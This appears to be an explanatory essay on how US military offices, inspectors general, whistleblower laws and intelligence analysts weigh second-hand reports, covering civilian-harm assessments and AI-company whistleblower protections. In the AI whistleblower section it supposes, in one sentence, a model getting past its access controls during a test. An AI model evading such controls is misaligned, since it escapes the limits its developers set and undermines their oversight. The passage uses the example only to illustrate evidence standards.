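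The military's logs can also block a report before anyone assesses it. In an initial review, staff compare the report with other reports and with data on US operations. If they find no operation that could have caused the harm, they may recommend going no further. But a report of a real strike may match nothing in the logs if a survivor names the neighbouring village or a newspaper prints the wrong date. To reduce missed matches, the Instruction directs staff to search a wide enough area and period, and to go back to the source if the date, time or location is missing.

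If a log includes 95% of strikes, and the search is wide enough to match 80% of the true reports of those strikes, 24% of all true reports will still go unmatched. Widening the search would match some of these, but it would also produce more chance matches with unrelated strikes. A failed match is a reason to doubt a report, but the office should keep it in case a better location or a missing log entry turns up.

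### What outside reports added

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 deaths and 243 injuries to three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025. Because the area was contested, the assessors did not interview witnesses or visit the sites, and relied on intelligence, imagery and open-source reporting. If the department had required an account from someone it could question, it would have counted none of these deaths. It is still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen reported by non-governmental organisations.

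An outside report can also lead investigators to see more in their own footage. Africa Command had acknowledged that a strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018 killed a woman and a child. After civil society organisations sent in further information, the command opened a new assessment. Its staff reviewed the earlier assessments, interviewed more people and used new methods to examine the strike video, which the military had held all along. In 2025 they concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

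Africa Command acted on six reports of civilian harm in 2025, two from civil society organisations and four from open sources. By the end of the year it had decided three of the cases and found in one that a US operation had killed a civilian. Six reports are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the command would have had nothing to assess that year if it had accepted only what its own personnel saw.

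The Department of War says its counts differ from those of outside groups partly because it has planning data and intelligence that outsiders cannot see. Some of these groups interview people on the ground, and others rely heavily on the media. The department considers this information valuable but sometimes incomplete or inaccurate on its own. Assessors must also consider whether an adversary has spread false reports, a realistic danger in war.

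These are good reasons to test an outside report against military data, but not to treat the military data as decisive, because those data may contain the mistake that caused the strike. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* describes a US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war and killed more than 100 children. According to early accounts of an investigation that the Pentagon has not published, outdated US intelligence led to the attack. If so, a reviewer who checked the strike against the same intelligence would have concluded that it hit the right building. Corroboration has to come from a source that does not share the error, such as someone who knew the building was a school.

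### Instruction 3000.17 in 2026

The Instruction is still official policy, and the Department of War cites it as the procedure behind its latest figures, but many of the staff who carried it out have gone. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command, which oversees operations in the Middle East, had wanted to keep its 16 staff and considered nine the minimum it needed, but was left with one.

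The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) evaluated how well the department had carried out the 2022 plan that led to the Instruction. The evaluation found that the department made progress until early 2025, but that officials then effectively began shutting down parts of the programme, as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. An analysis in Just Security argues that the Pentagon is violating its own policy and federal law.

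One of the losses was a database of civilian harm. The Intercept (2026) reported that on 14 May the commander of the Iran campaign dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. In an evaluation released the same day, the inspector general noted that the military had stopped funding the database, which could have helped check such reports. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Software may help a small staff read reports faster, but it cannot check them against missing records.

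The cuts also make it harder to interpret a count of zero. Southern Command, which directs US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, assessed that its operations in 2025 had caused no civilian casualties. When the monitoring group Airwars tried to submit documentation of civilian casualties, the command replied that it lacked the infrastructure to deal with such reports, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. A command that cannot process outside reports will count few civilian deaths even if its strikes kill many. The zero may also reflect whom the command classes as a civilian.

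The programme may partly recover. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff, and ProPublica's sources said senior commanders supported the idea. But ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that the US planned to send no delegation to a meeting of the international forum on civilian harm that it co-founded, although a Pentagon spokesperson had previously said the department remained committed to its responsibilities.

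### Where the losses are largest

The chance that an office hears about an event from an eyewitness depends on how many people saw it and how likely each is to report. If each of *n* witnesses reports with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one first-hand report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares witnesses who each have a 10% chance of reporting with frightened or hard-to-reach witnesses, who each have a 1% chance.

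| Number of witnesses | Chance of a first-hand report if each reports 10% of the time | Chance if each reports 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 354 | Almost 100% | 97% |

The last row uses the number of witnesses in the flight 587 investigation. An office that accepts only first-hand accounts would almost always learn of a crash seen by that many people, but it would usually miss an event seen only by one nurse beside a bed, or by five survivors in territory that an armed group controls. The formula also overestimates the chance of hearing from frightened witnesses, because they tend to fear the same employer or militia and so stay silent together.

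Accepting second-hand reports gives each witness's account more ways to reach the office. Suppose the packer is the only person who saw the forklift, and she has a 10% chance of reporting it herself. If she tells five colleagues, and each of them also has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that the office hears about the accident rises to 47%.

Some harm has no eyewitness because it shows up only as a pattern across incidents. Suppose five drivers on different shifts each have trouble stopping the same forklift, and each blames a wet floor. A maintenance clerk who reads their five repair slips side by side notices the same truck number on all of them. He saw none of the near misses, so a rule that accepts only first-hand evidence would exclude his report, even though nobody else in the warehouse has reason to suspect the brakes.

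## Must a person who reports wrongdoing have seen it?

In September 2019 a complaint form caused a national controversy in the United States over how it treated second-hand reports. The form came from the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, an independent official who investigates complaints about the US spy agencies. Employees and contractors use it to bring an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of the law, to the intelligence committees of Congress. The version in use from May 2018 came with a background sheet, which the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Statement on Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2019) reproduces. In it, the office told employees that it could not find a concern credible without "reliable, first-hand information". If they had only heard about wrongdoing from a colleague, the colleague would have to file instead.

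### The complaint of August 2019

The statute did not require complainants to have seen the wrongdoing they reported. They had to work for an intelligence agency or one of its contractors, and their allegation had to fit the legal definition of an urgent concern. The inspector general then had 14 calendar days to decide whether the information "appeared credible".

On 12 August 2019 an employee filed a complaint accusing President Donald Trump of using his office to solicit foreign interference in the 2020 election. Much of the complaint concerned a phone call between Trump and the president of Ukraine on 25 July. The employee had not listened to the call and said so in the complaint letter. On the form, the employee ticked one box for personal or direct knowledge of "events or records" and another for information from colleagues.

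Inspector General Michael Atkinson sent the complaint to the acting Director of National Intelligence on 26 August, 14 days after receiving it. He had found that the author had authorised access to the sources cited, direct knowledge of some of the alleged conduct, and expertise in much of the subject. His staff's preliminary review had also found other information supporting the allegations. This information should count most, since access and expertise show only that the author was well placed to learn about the call and understand it. But the office's public statement does not identify the supporting information, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came from the same colleagues who had spoken to the author.

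Although the law did not require first-hand knowledge, the office acknowledged that it would have been much less likely to find the complaint credible within 14 days if the complainant had offered only second-hand or unsubstantiated claims.

Critics accused the office of dropping a requirement for first-hand knowledge so that it could accept this complaint. A replacement form with a revision date of August 2019 made them more suspicious, but the complainant had used the old form. On 30 September the office replied that it could not add conditions that were not in the law. It also said it had not rejected any filing for lack of first-hand knowledge since Atkinson started work on 29 May 2018, five days after the old form took effect.

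That record doesn't show that the background sheet was harmless, because an employee who had only heard about wrongdoing from a colleague might well have read the sheet and decided not to file.

The replacement, the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Disclosure of Urgent Concern Form* (2019), had one box for "direct and personal knowledge" and another for "I heard about it from others". Neither answer disqualified the complaint. The Inspector General's *IC Whistleblower Protection Act Disclosure Form* (2024) has no such question. Complainants must be as specific as possible about dates, places and the people involved. They must also certify that everything is true to the best of their knowledge and belief, and knowingly making a false statement is a crime.

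Removing the question was probably a mistake. An employee can honestly certify a story that came from a colleague, and an investigator may not notice that it is second-hand. The 2019 version recorded, at least roughly, how the employee knew, without turning anyone away.

In September 2019, the acting director at first kept the complaint from Congress. The official reason was that Justice Department lawyers had concluded that the call fell outside the definition of an urgent concern, not that the complaint contained hearsay. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, explains that Congress later widened that definition and gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent. If an inspector general does not find a complaint credible, the complainant may still take it directly to the intelligence committees, after giving notice and following security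 instructions. A mistake at intake is therefore less final than in an office with no alternative route.

### Rumour and the cost of an inquiry

Senator Lindsey Graham objected in 2019 that hearsay could not support a conviction even for a parking offence. His objection applies to findings, and Atkinson had not made a finding on whether the allegations were true. The White House had also already released its own memorandum of the call. It was not a verbatim transcript, but it gave readers an official record to compare with the complaint, so it mattered much less that the complainant had not heard the call.

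A better argument for a first-hand rule is that an inquiry can hurt an innocent person even if it clears him. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made this case in September 2025. He said that officers facing a complaint could not be promoted, take command or move to a new post until investigators cleared them, Joint Base San Antonio reported. Some current and former officials told Reuters that people in the military use complaints to settle scores, which is easy to do if an office investigates every rumour.

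How much evidence an office should demand before opening an inquiry depends on how much worse it is to miss a real case than to investigate an innocent person. If the office considers a missed case 20 times as bad, it should open an inquiry whenever the probability of wrongdoing is above about 5% (1 in 21). If an inquiry stalls a career, the office might consider a missed case only three times as bad, which raises the threshold to 25%. In the forklift example, the packer's story would pass the 25% threshold after one retelling, when the probability of speeding was 34%, but not after five, when it was 16%.

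The office can also make the inquiry less damaging. According to Air University, Hegseth's memo on discrimination complaints allowed commanders to withhold awards, promotions and retirements only if an investigation indicated that the complaint was likely to be substantiated. This rule excludes no one's evidence and still protects an innocent officer from much of the harm Hegseth described.

### The Pentagon's changes since 2025

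Hegseth went further in a separate memo of 30 September 2025 on inspector general complaints. MeriTalk reports that he ordered a "credibility assessment" of every complaint within seven days. Offices had to dismiss complaints they found non-credible, including those that lacked new evidence or came more than a year after the event. They also had to track people who complained repeatedly. Task & Purpose adds that the memo called for using AI in the assessment.

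The Army put its version into effect with a directive of 19 March 2026. According to STL.News' *Army IG Overhaul Restores Command Authority* (2026), an Army inspector general now has seven duty days to assess a misconduct complaint and close it as non-credible, refer it to a commander or keep it for further work. Complaints that the Defense Department's hotline refers for action are exempt from this assessment.

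The Army's test does not require first-hand knowledge. Credible information must be "attributable or corroborated" and give grounds for a reasonable official to inquire further, but it doesn't have to show that misconduct is more likely than not. Speculation is not enough, and known facts must not clearly contradict the information. On a natural reading, a soldier who repeats a named witness's account meets the first condition because the information is attributable. An anonymous letter could meet it if a log or another witness supported the story, while an anonymous rumour that names nobody would fail.

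This is a more sensible test than the intelligence office's old background sheet, but the deadline could still exclude many of the complaints that the sheet did. An investigator can question an eyewitness on the day she complains. If the complainant only heard the story, the investigator first has to find the eyewitness, who may be deployed or reluctant to talk. The deadline of seven duty days usually amounts to about nine calendar days, and Atkinson took 14 days to review a complaint whose author had some direct knowledge.

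Don Christensen, a former chief prosecutor for the Air Force, told The Gazette that seven days was impossibly short for a professional to work through the evidence. A supporter of the changes told the newspaper that short deadlines were needed because memories fade and rumours spread quickly. Both are good reasons to interview witnesses early, as the research on memory suggests, but neither justifies closing a file because nobody could be reached in the first week.

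There is also little evidence of the problem. In The Independent's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*, Christensen said he knew of no data showing a crisis of serial complaints, and the article noted that Hegseth had offered no evidence that people had "weaponized" the system. At the time, the Pentagon's inspector general was investigating Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal.

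The military has also restricted anonymous complaints, which raise a different problem from second-hand ones, because whether a writer gives their name doesn't show whether they saw the wrongdoing. Military Times' *Navy restricts process for anonymously reporting harassment and discrimination* (2026) reports that the Navy no longer processes anonymous allegations as complaints under its equal opportunity programme, which covers unlawful discrimination and sexual harassment. Commanders may still act on them, and sailors can instead make a confidential report, in which they give their names to the staff who receive it. An investigator can then ask the sailor how they know, but a sailor who distrusts those staff may not report anything.

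### When a claimant wants a reward

Some US laws pay people who expose wrongdoing, which gives the government an extra reason to care where their information came from. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of any money recovered. Until 2010, if the allegations were already public through, for example, a news report or a government hearing, the claimant generally had to be an "original source" with "direct and independent knowledge" of the information behind them. This prevented people who had only read about a fraud in a newspaper from suing for a share of the money. The requirement did not apply if the allegations were not yet public.

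In *Rockwell International v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court applied the condition strictly. James Stone was an engineer at Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant in Colorado that Rockwell ran for the government. The plant planned to mix toxic sludge with cement to form solid blocks. Stone predicted that the blocks would fail because the piping would not remove the sludge from the ponds properly, and he left the company in 1986. Some of the blocks failed, and a jury found that Rockwell had made false claims after he left. But according to the case presented at trial, the blocks failed because a foreman had used too little cement.

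The Court held that Stone lacked direct and independent knowledge because he had predicted the failure without knowing that it happened, and had been wrong about the cause. He lost his share of the award, though the government kept its judgment. Stone's warning was much better than a rumour, since he had worked at the plant and studied the design, but it was still an inference about the future, and he had no first-hand knowledge of the events that made Rockwell liable.

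Congress removed the word "direct" in 2010. A claimant can now qualify by having knowledge that is independent of the public allegations and materially adds to them, or by having told the government before the allegations became public. An accountant who learns new details of a fraud from a colleague may therefore qualify even if she never saw a false invoice, but someone who only repeats a newspaper article still cannot.

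The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, adopted a similar approach in 2011. Under its Rule 21F-4, a whistleblower's information must come from independent knowledge or analysis. That knowledge can come from "experiences, communications and observations" in the person's business or social life, so a conversation can be enough. The rule excludes some sources, such as privileged legal advice. The SEC pays only if the information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million, so a whistleblower should not earn money from a false rumour, though it may waste investigators' time.

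### What people at AI companies must know

Employees of AI companies are often in Stone's position, because they want to warn about harm that has not happened yet. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

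California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

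That standard does not require the employee to have seen the danger. A safety researcher could rely on a colleague's account of a test if it gave her reasonable cause for her belief. The limits on who is covered and how serious the danger must be are likely to exclude more people than this standard does. A salesperson who saw the same test result herself would not have this protection, because assessing such risks is not her job. Other employment laws might still protect her.

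The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report a violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", or a security lapse that might allow someone to steal advanced AI technology. They would only have to reasonably believe that the conduct fell into one of these categories. The bill covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and suitable people inside the company, but not to the press. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay.

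In a statement from Senator Coons's office (2025), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill by arguing that AI employees have "firsthand knowledge" of dangerous practices. That is a fair argument for protecting insiders, but the bill doesn't require firsthand knowledge for protection. An engineer who hears from a colleague that a model got past its access controls during a test may reasonably believe it if the colleague names the model and the date. A remark that "the new model is out of control" would give her much less evidence. She also wouldn't necessarily lose the bill's protection for a mistaken prediction like Stone's, as long as it was reasonable when she made it.

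The bill is not yet law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it was still pending on 5 November, after its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But the Senate's version of the defence bill failed to reach the floor in a 50–46 vote, according to POGO (2026), a government watchdog group. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain as of 17 November.

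A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, could also affect the Californian law. This discussion draft in the House of Representatives has its own whistleblower protections. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Whether it would override SB 53's protections for employees would depend on the final wording.

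The European Union's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through the same system, so the office can ask them how they know what they report. Protection from retaliation comes from the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules from 2 August 2026. Sending a report does not in itself guarantee that protection.

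The directive protects a person only if she learned the information through work and had reasonable grounds to believe it was true when she reported it. Reasonable suspicions count, even without proof. But the directive's preamble rules out protection for "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay", a phrase that the two American texts lack. If "unsubstantiated" applies to both nouns, as seems likely, an engineer who repeats a colleague's detailed account and attaches the test log should still be protected. An employee with only a colleague's word would be less sure of protection and might reasonably hesitate to write to the AI Office.

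## How do military investigations treat second-hand evidence?

In the US Army, once an office accepts a report, an investigating officer usually has to find out whether it is true. The officer can consult a lawyer but need not be one. Commanders follow the procedure in Army Regulation 15-6 to investigate fatal accidents, lost equipment, hazing and abusive leadership. It lets the officer use almost any relevant evidence, including hearsay. The Army instead guards against weak evidence through rules on who investigates, how much proof a finding needs, and what an accused soldier can do before the Army acts on the finding.

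The rules on evidence described below come from the previous edition of the U.S. Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016). Bracknell's *The Army’s ‘New’ Investigative Standards Are Not New at All* discusses the current edition, dated 22 June 2025. According to Global Military Justice Reform's *New changes to U.S. Army reg on investigations* (2025), the controversy over it concerned three paragraphs on opening investigations and punishing false complaints. The rules on evidence have probably changed much less than those paragraphs.

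### From complaint to finding

The 2025 edition added a step before evidence gathering, in which the official who receives a complaint must assess whether it contains enough credible information to justify going further. The official applies the same test as Army inspectors general, which requires information to be "attributable or corroborated". Under the U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-07 (Standardization of Investigation and Personnel Action Processes)* (2025), information is attributable only if the official can authenticate it, and the original source should be "reasonably valid or verifiable".

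This wording focuses on the original source rather than the person who passed the evidence on. A screenshot forwarded by a soldier, for example, is not enough unless someone can establish whose phone it came from.

Anonymous complaints are harder to fit into the test. In Task & Purpose's *Army will look for false accusations, consider ‘credibility’ in misconduct cases*, the former Air Force lawyer Rachel VanLandingham said that soldiers who fear a vindictive commander will not sign their names, and that ten unsigned complaints about him should prompt an investigation. An Army official replied that nobody can ask the writer of a vague anonymous complaint a follow-up question. Both points are fair, but ten letters that describe different incidents and give dates are not vague, and a commander could reasonably treat them as corroborating one another, although ten letters about the same incident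 might all come from one soldier.

If the complaint passes, the commander chooses among three procedures. A preliminary inquiry establishes how large the problem is and who the witnesses are. In an administrative investigation, an investigating officer collects evidence informally and writes a report with findings. A board of officers is the most formal, and only a board can make an accused soldier a respondent, who has a right to a lawyer and a hearing.

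Any commander may order an inquiry or an administrative investigation, but a more senior officer must order one that involves deaths, destroyed aircraft or damage of $2 million or more. The 2016 edition barred likely witnesses and anyone with a real or apparent bias from ordering an investigation. According to the U.S. Army training slides *Administrative Investigations* (2022), the investigating officer should also be impartial and senior to anyone under investigation. These rules address the concern about motive that led the Supreme Court to exclude the railway's own accident statement in *Palmer v. Hoffman*.

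The appointment memorandum lists the questions to answer, and a lawyer briefs the officer before the work begins. The officer collects documents and interviews witnesses. A preponderance of the evidence must support each finding, the same standard that the Pentagon's assessors use for civilian deaths. The officer must cite the evidence for each finding and, if the evidence could support a different conclusion, explain why the chosen one is more probable.

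Under the 2016 rules, the weight of the evidence depends on factors such as a witness's opportunity to know the facts and ability to recall them, not on the number of witnesses or exhibits. If three colleagues repeat the packer's story about the forklift, their statements should therefore carry no more weight than hers.

A lawyer then reviews the report for procedural errors and checks whether there is enough evidence for the findings. Finally, the commander who ordered the investigation usually approves, rejects or replaces the findings, or sends the case back for more work. The regulation lists a witness's demeanour among the things to weigh, but the commander has normally met none of the witnesses and can learn about their demeanour only from what the investigating officer wrote down.

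### What an investigating officer may use

Under the 2016 edition, an investigating officer may accept "anything that a reasonable person would consider relevant and material". Police reports and medical records qualify even if the people who prepared them cannot testify. The officer could accept the police report in *Johnson v. Lutz*, which New York's highest court excluded because it rested on what bystanders had told the police. Direct testimony from witnesses is "preferable", but the officer may also use their earlier statements, spoken or written, sworn or unsworn, whether or not the witnesses are available.

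A stricter rule would be hard to follow because investigating officers generally cannot issue subpoenas. Commanders can order soldiers and federal employees to testify, but the officer can only invite other civilians to do so. If a shopkeeper saw an Army truck hit a pedestrian and will speak only to the local police, the officer may have to rely on the police report for the shopkeeper's account.

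The regulation bars some evidence. An officer may not use privileged communications with a lawyer, spouse, member of the clergy or psychotherapist, or the results of a lie detector test without the consent of the person who took it. The regulation also excludes confessions obtained by unlawful coercion, and evidence from a search that members of the armed forces knew to be unlawful, unless someone would inevitably have found it anyway. With limited exceptions, it excludes an alleged victim's sexual history. Most of these limits protect rights or privacy, and none excludes a statement merely because it is second-hand.

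In an administrative investigation, the investigating officer may not rely on the content of an "off the record" remark but may use it to find other evidence. For example, if a mechanic says privately that someone altered the maintenance log, the officer can compare the log with the invoices for spare parts. Any finding must rest on the invoices, which go into the report, where the lawyer and the accused soldier can examine them.

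Army guidance on interviews is less satisfactory. The regulation requires written statements to be in the witness's own words and forbids the officer from coaching the witness. But *Investigations*, a chapter of an older Army legal manual for commanders, suggests that the best method is for the officer to discuss the events with the witness, take notes, and write a statement for the witness to sign. The 4th Infantry Division and Fort Carson's *Army Regulation 15-6 Investigation Guide for Informal Investigations* (2010) prefers statements in the witness's own handwriting and describes tape recordings as typically "unnecessary and not advisable".

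That was poor advice, given how much Lamb and colleagues found missing from trained investigators' notes. A witness who reads the statement before signing can correct some errors, but a tired private may sign an officer's phrasing because it sounds about right. The 2016 edition lets officers record interviews if they tell the witness first, but they should also consult the legal adviser because recording laws vary by place.

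### The Navy's version

The Navy and Marine Corps follow the Manual of the Judge Advocate General (JAGMAN). Semper Admin Portal's *Evidence, Witnesses, and Warnings*, a guide for Marine Corps administrative staff, summarises the manual's section on evidence. The standard of proof is again a preponderance of the evidence, and the investigating officer collects documents, physical objects and testimony. Courtroom evidence rules apply to courts-martial, not to Navy investigations such as the one behind *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey*.

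The guide tells officers to have the witness sign the statement under oath at the interview, and warns that a signature added later carries less force. The Army regulation instead lets the investigating officer decide whether to use an oath, unless the commander requires one. An oath may discourage lying, but it does not prevent a witness from being honestly mistaken or repeating someone else's mistake.

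The Navy also lets investigators use witness statements from criminal investigators, the civilian police and other inquiries if they add a cross-reference. Without one, a later reader who finds the same police interview in two Navy reports may mistake it for two separate interviews that agree.

### The fire report

The Army legal manual illustrates the preference for direct sources with a hypothetical fire on a base. The investigating officer attaches the standard fire report and relies on it for the probable cause and the value of the loss. He knows that the fire chief was at the fire, but the base's engineer prepared the report and signed it "For the Fire Chief".

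The manual treats this as a misuse of documentary evidence. The signature block suggests that the report gives the chief's own account, but the engineer may have spoken to the chief at length, copied a firefighter's notes or worked out the cause himself. The officer doesn't know which, though he could have asked. The manual says he should have taken statements from the chief and others who were there about what they saw and how they explained it, and used the report only as secondary evidence.

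The report's second fault is that it gave only final figures for the loss, so nobody could check how the engineer had reached them. The officer should have obtained accurate costs, including depreciation, salvage value and repairs. The fire chief would be little help with these. If the engineer had inspected the building and priced the repairs, he might be the best source on the loss but a poor one on the cause.

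The officer was not wrong to attach the report, but should also have gone to the chief, who could be reached. If the chief had died or left the country, the report might have been the best evidence available, and the 2016 edition would have allowed a finding that relied on it. The general rule in the Fort Carson guide is that officers should collect relevant information whatever its source, but get the best available "from the most direct source".

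In a second example from the manual, Sergeant Doe says he saw Sergeant Jones, and nobody else, in the area where a fire began. A criminal investigator reports that someone started the fire by lighting sticks with matches. Under the manual, the officer could find that Jones lit the fire, although no witness saw him do it. Even if all the evidence is first-hand and accurate, the finding could still be wrong, for instance if another soldier had left shortly before Doe arrived.

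### When a career is at stake

Air Force discharge boards consider whether the service should remove one of its members. Crnkovich and Merzel (2020) argue that free use of hearsay before these boards can be unfair when a career is at stake. A respondent before a formal board can cross-examine the witnesses who appear, but cannot ask someone who gave only a written statement how good the light was or whether they had a grudge.

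A person accused in an Army administrative investigation has even fewer rights. No one is designated a respondent, so no one has the right to call or cross-examine witnesses, even though the officer may make findings against a named soldier. The Army says that protection comes later. Before a commander takes final action on the findings, the soldier must normally receive written notice and the supporting evidence, and have at least ten days to respond. Someone who finds new evidence can generally ask within a year for the findings to be reconsidered, unless the Army has already taken an action that has its own safeguards.

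Allowing hearsay can also be defended on grounds of accuracy. A board can hear it without believing it, and a ban would sometimes hurt the accused, who might need a letter from a friend on another continent. The question is whether boards discount hearsay enough. If a board initially put the probability of misconduct at 30%, direct testimony as strong as the packer's (a likelihood ratio of 9) would raise it to 79%, and the same account after one retelling (a ratio of about 4.6) would raise it to 66%.

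Both figures exceed 50%, so both would support a finding. If many cases had evidence of this strength, about one finding in three would be wrong with hearsay, compared with about one in five with direct testimony. Even a board that weighed the hearsay perfectly would make these errors, because a preponderance is a low standard for ending a career. The ten days for a written reply will prevent some of them, mainly where the accused can produce a record or another witness and not just deny the allegation.

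The objection is therefore strong when the original witness is available and the board reads a statement instead. The services could keep hearsay admissible and still require the board to call that witness, or to record why it could not, before recommending a discharge.

Second-hand evidence is one source of unfairness, and not necessarily the largest. Robert Capovilla, a former Army lawyer who represents accused soldiers, told Task & Purpose that untrained investigators who did not understand the definition of sexual harassment had "almost universally" concluded that it occurred. An officer can misapply the definition even with a perfect recording of the incident. The 2025 edition assigns formal sexual harassment complaints to specially trained investigators from outside the chain of command, which Capovilla welcomed.

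He also said that long investigations do irreversible damage even to soldiers who win. During an investigation the Army places a "flag" on the soldier's file, which can delay promotions and moves, and the defence lawyer Daniel Conway described cases that lasted four to six months. The Army no longer flags soldiers during the initial credibility assessment, and the 2025 directive lets some senior commanders waive most of a flag's effects in less serious cases. Both changes reduce the harm that checking a second-hand report can do to a soldier, which weakens the argument for refusing to look at one.

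### Two investigations of one accident

After a serious accident, the Army may run a safety investigation and a legal investigation of the same event. The safety investigation is meant to prevent another accident, and the Army may not use it to punish anyone. The legal investigation collects evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims and discipline, and follows Regulation 15-6. According to the 2022 training slides, a legal investigation is mandatory for Class A accidents, which include those that cause a death, a permanent total disability or at least $2 million in damage.

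Separating safety investigations from disciplinary ones gives witnesses less reason to withhold what they know. Suppose a truck's brakes fail on a hill and a mechanic knows that he skipped an inspection. If he could lose his rank over what he says in the safety interview, he has good reason to keep quiet, and other trucks may stay on the road with the same fault. He is more likely to tell a safety investigator who cannot use his answer against him.

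The legal investigator should share everything with the Army's safety centre. In return, the safety centre can share photographs, documents that both investigations need and other purely factual material, but not witness statements or its own conclusions. The legal investigator can therefore obtain the truck's maintenance records and photographs of the brakes, but has to interview the mechanic separately. If the legal investigator suspects the mechanic of an offence, the mechanic must first be told that he has the right to remain silent.

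This arrangement deliberately keeps first-hand evidence from the legal investigator, who may conclude that the evidence does not establish why the brakes failed, while the safety investigator identifies the missed inspection. A family suing over the accident loses useful evidence as a result. The Army accepts this because it expects to learn more about hazards when witnesses can speak safely.

A legal investigator who copied the safety report's conclusion would appear to confirm it, although both reports rested on the same interviews. If the safety and legal teams question a mechanic separately, any agreement about the cause is better evidence, though both teams still depend on the mechanic's memory.

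### How intelligence officers grade second-hand reports

Military intelligence officers can seldom insist on first-hand evidence, since much of what they receive comes from informants, prisoners and allied services. They grade second-hand reports instead of excluding them. US and allied forces commonly use a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility, though the wording differs slightly between services.

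| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter reflects the source's record, and the number reflects how well the report fits with other information. Suppose a usually reliable informant says tanks crossed a bridge yesterday, but engineers know the bridge collapsed last week. An officer might rate that report B5. A stranger's tip that two independent patrols have confirmed could receive an F1. An F or a 6 means the officer has no basis for judging the source or the report, not that either is bad.

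Neither symbol records how the source learned the information. A report from an informant with an excellent record can receive an A even if it repeats a market rumour and nobody knows who started it. Similarly, an officer may give a 1, the grade for confirmed information, to a rumour that three informants all heard from the same trader.

The system also depends on officers judging the source and the information separately. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied ratings from an Army field exercise and found that officers tended to give matching grades such as A1, B2 and C3, and seldom gave mixed ones such as B5. Some matching is expected, since reliable sources should be right more often. But the same pattern would appear if officers formed one overall impression and used it to choose both the letter and the number. A reader who treated the two as separate evidence would then count that impression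 twice.

Samet (1975) examined how Army intelligence officers interpreted the grades when estimating whether information was true. The number influenced them more than the letter, and officers attached quite different probabilities to the same grade. An officer reading a report graded "probably true" could therefore have more confidence in it than the officer who graded it had intended.

More recently, Mandel and colleagues gave professional intelligence analysts different combinations of the two ratings and asked how likely the information was to be accurate. The more the ratings conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with one another, and the less consistent they were when they judged the same combination again. The analysts saw only the ratings, not the reports, so they may do better in ordinary work, where they can read what the source said.

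A two-part system improves on a single scale mainly when the two grades differ, so disagreement over mixed grades is a serious problem. An analyst who reads "B5" has to guess whether the informant has made a rare mistake or the engineers are wrong about the bridge. A short note that the informant heard about the tanks from his cousin, and that the engineers' photograph is eight days old, would give the analyst two things to check.

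## How do aviation and drug-safety investigators treat second-hand evidence?

Civil aviation separates safety investigations from blame much as the US Army does. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes the international rules in an annex to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) makes preventing other accidents the sole objective of an accident investigation. It has no rule against hearsay.

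### How an air accident investigation collects evidence

Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. After a crash, the investigator in charge controls the wreckage and has free access to the flight recorders and air traffic control recordings. The authority must read out the recorders without delay and arrange autopsies of any flight crew who died. Where feasible, investigators also visit the site, examine the wreckage and take statements from witnesses. The country where the crash happened must photograph or otherwise preserve anything that might disappear.

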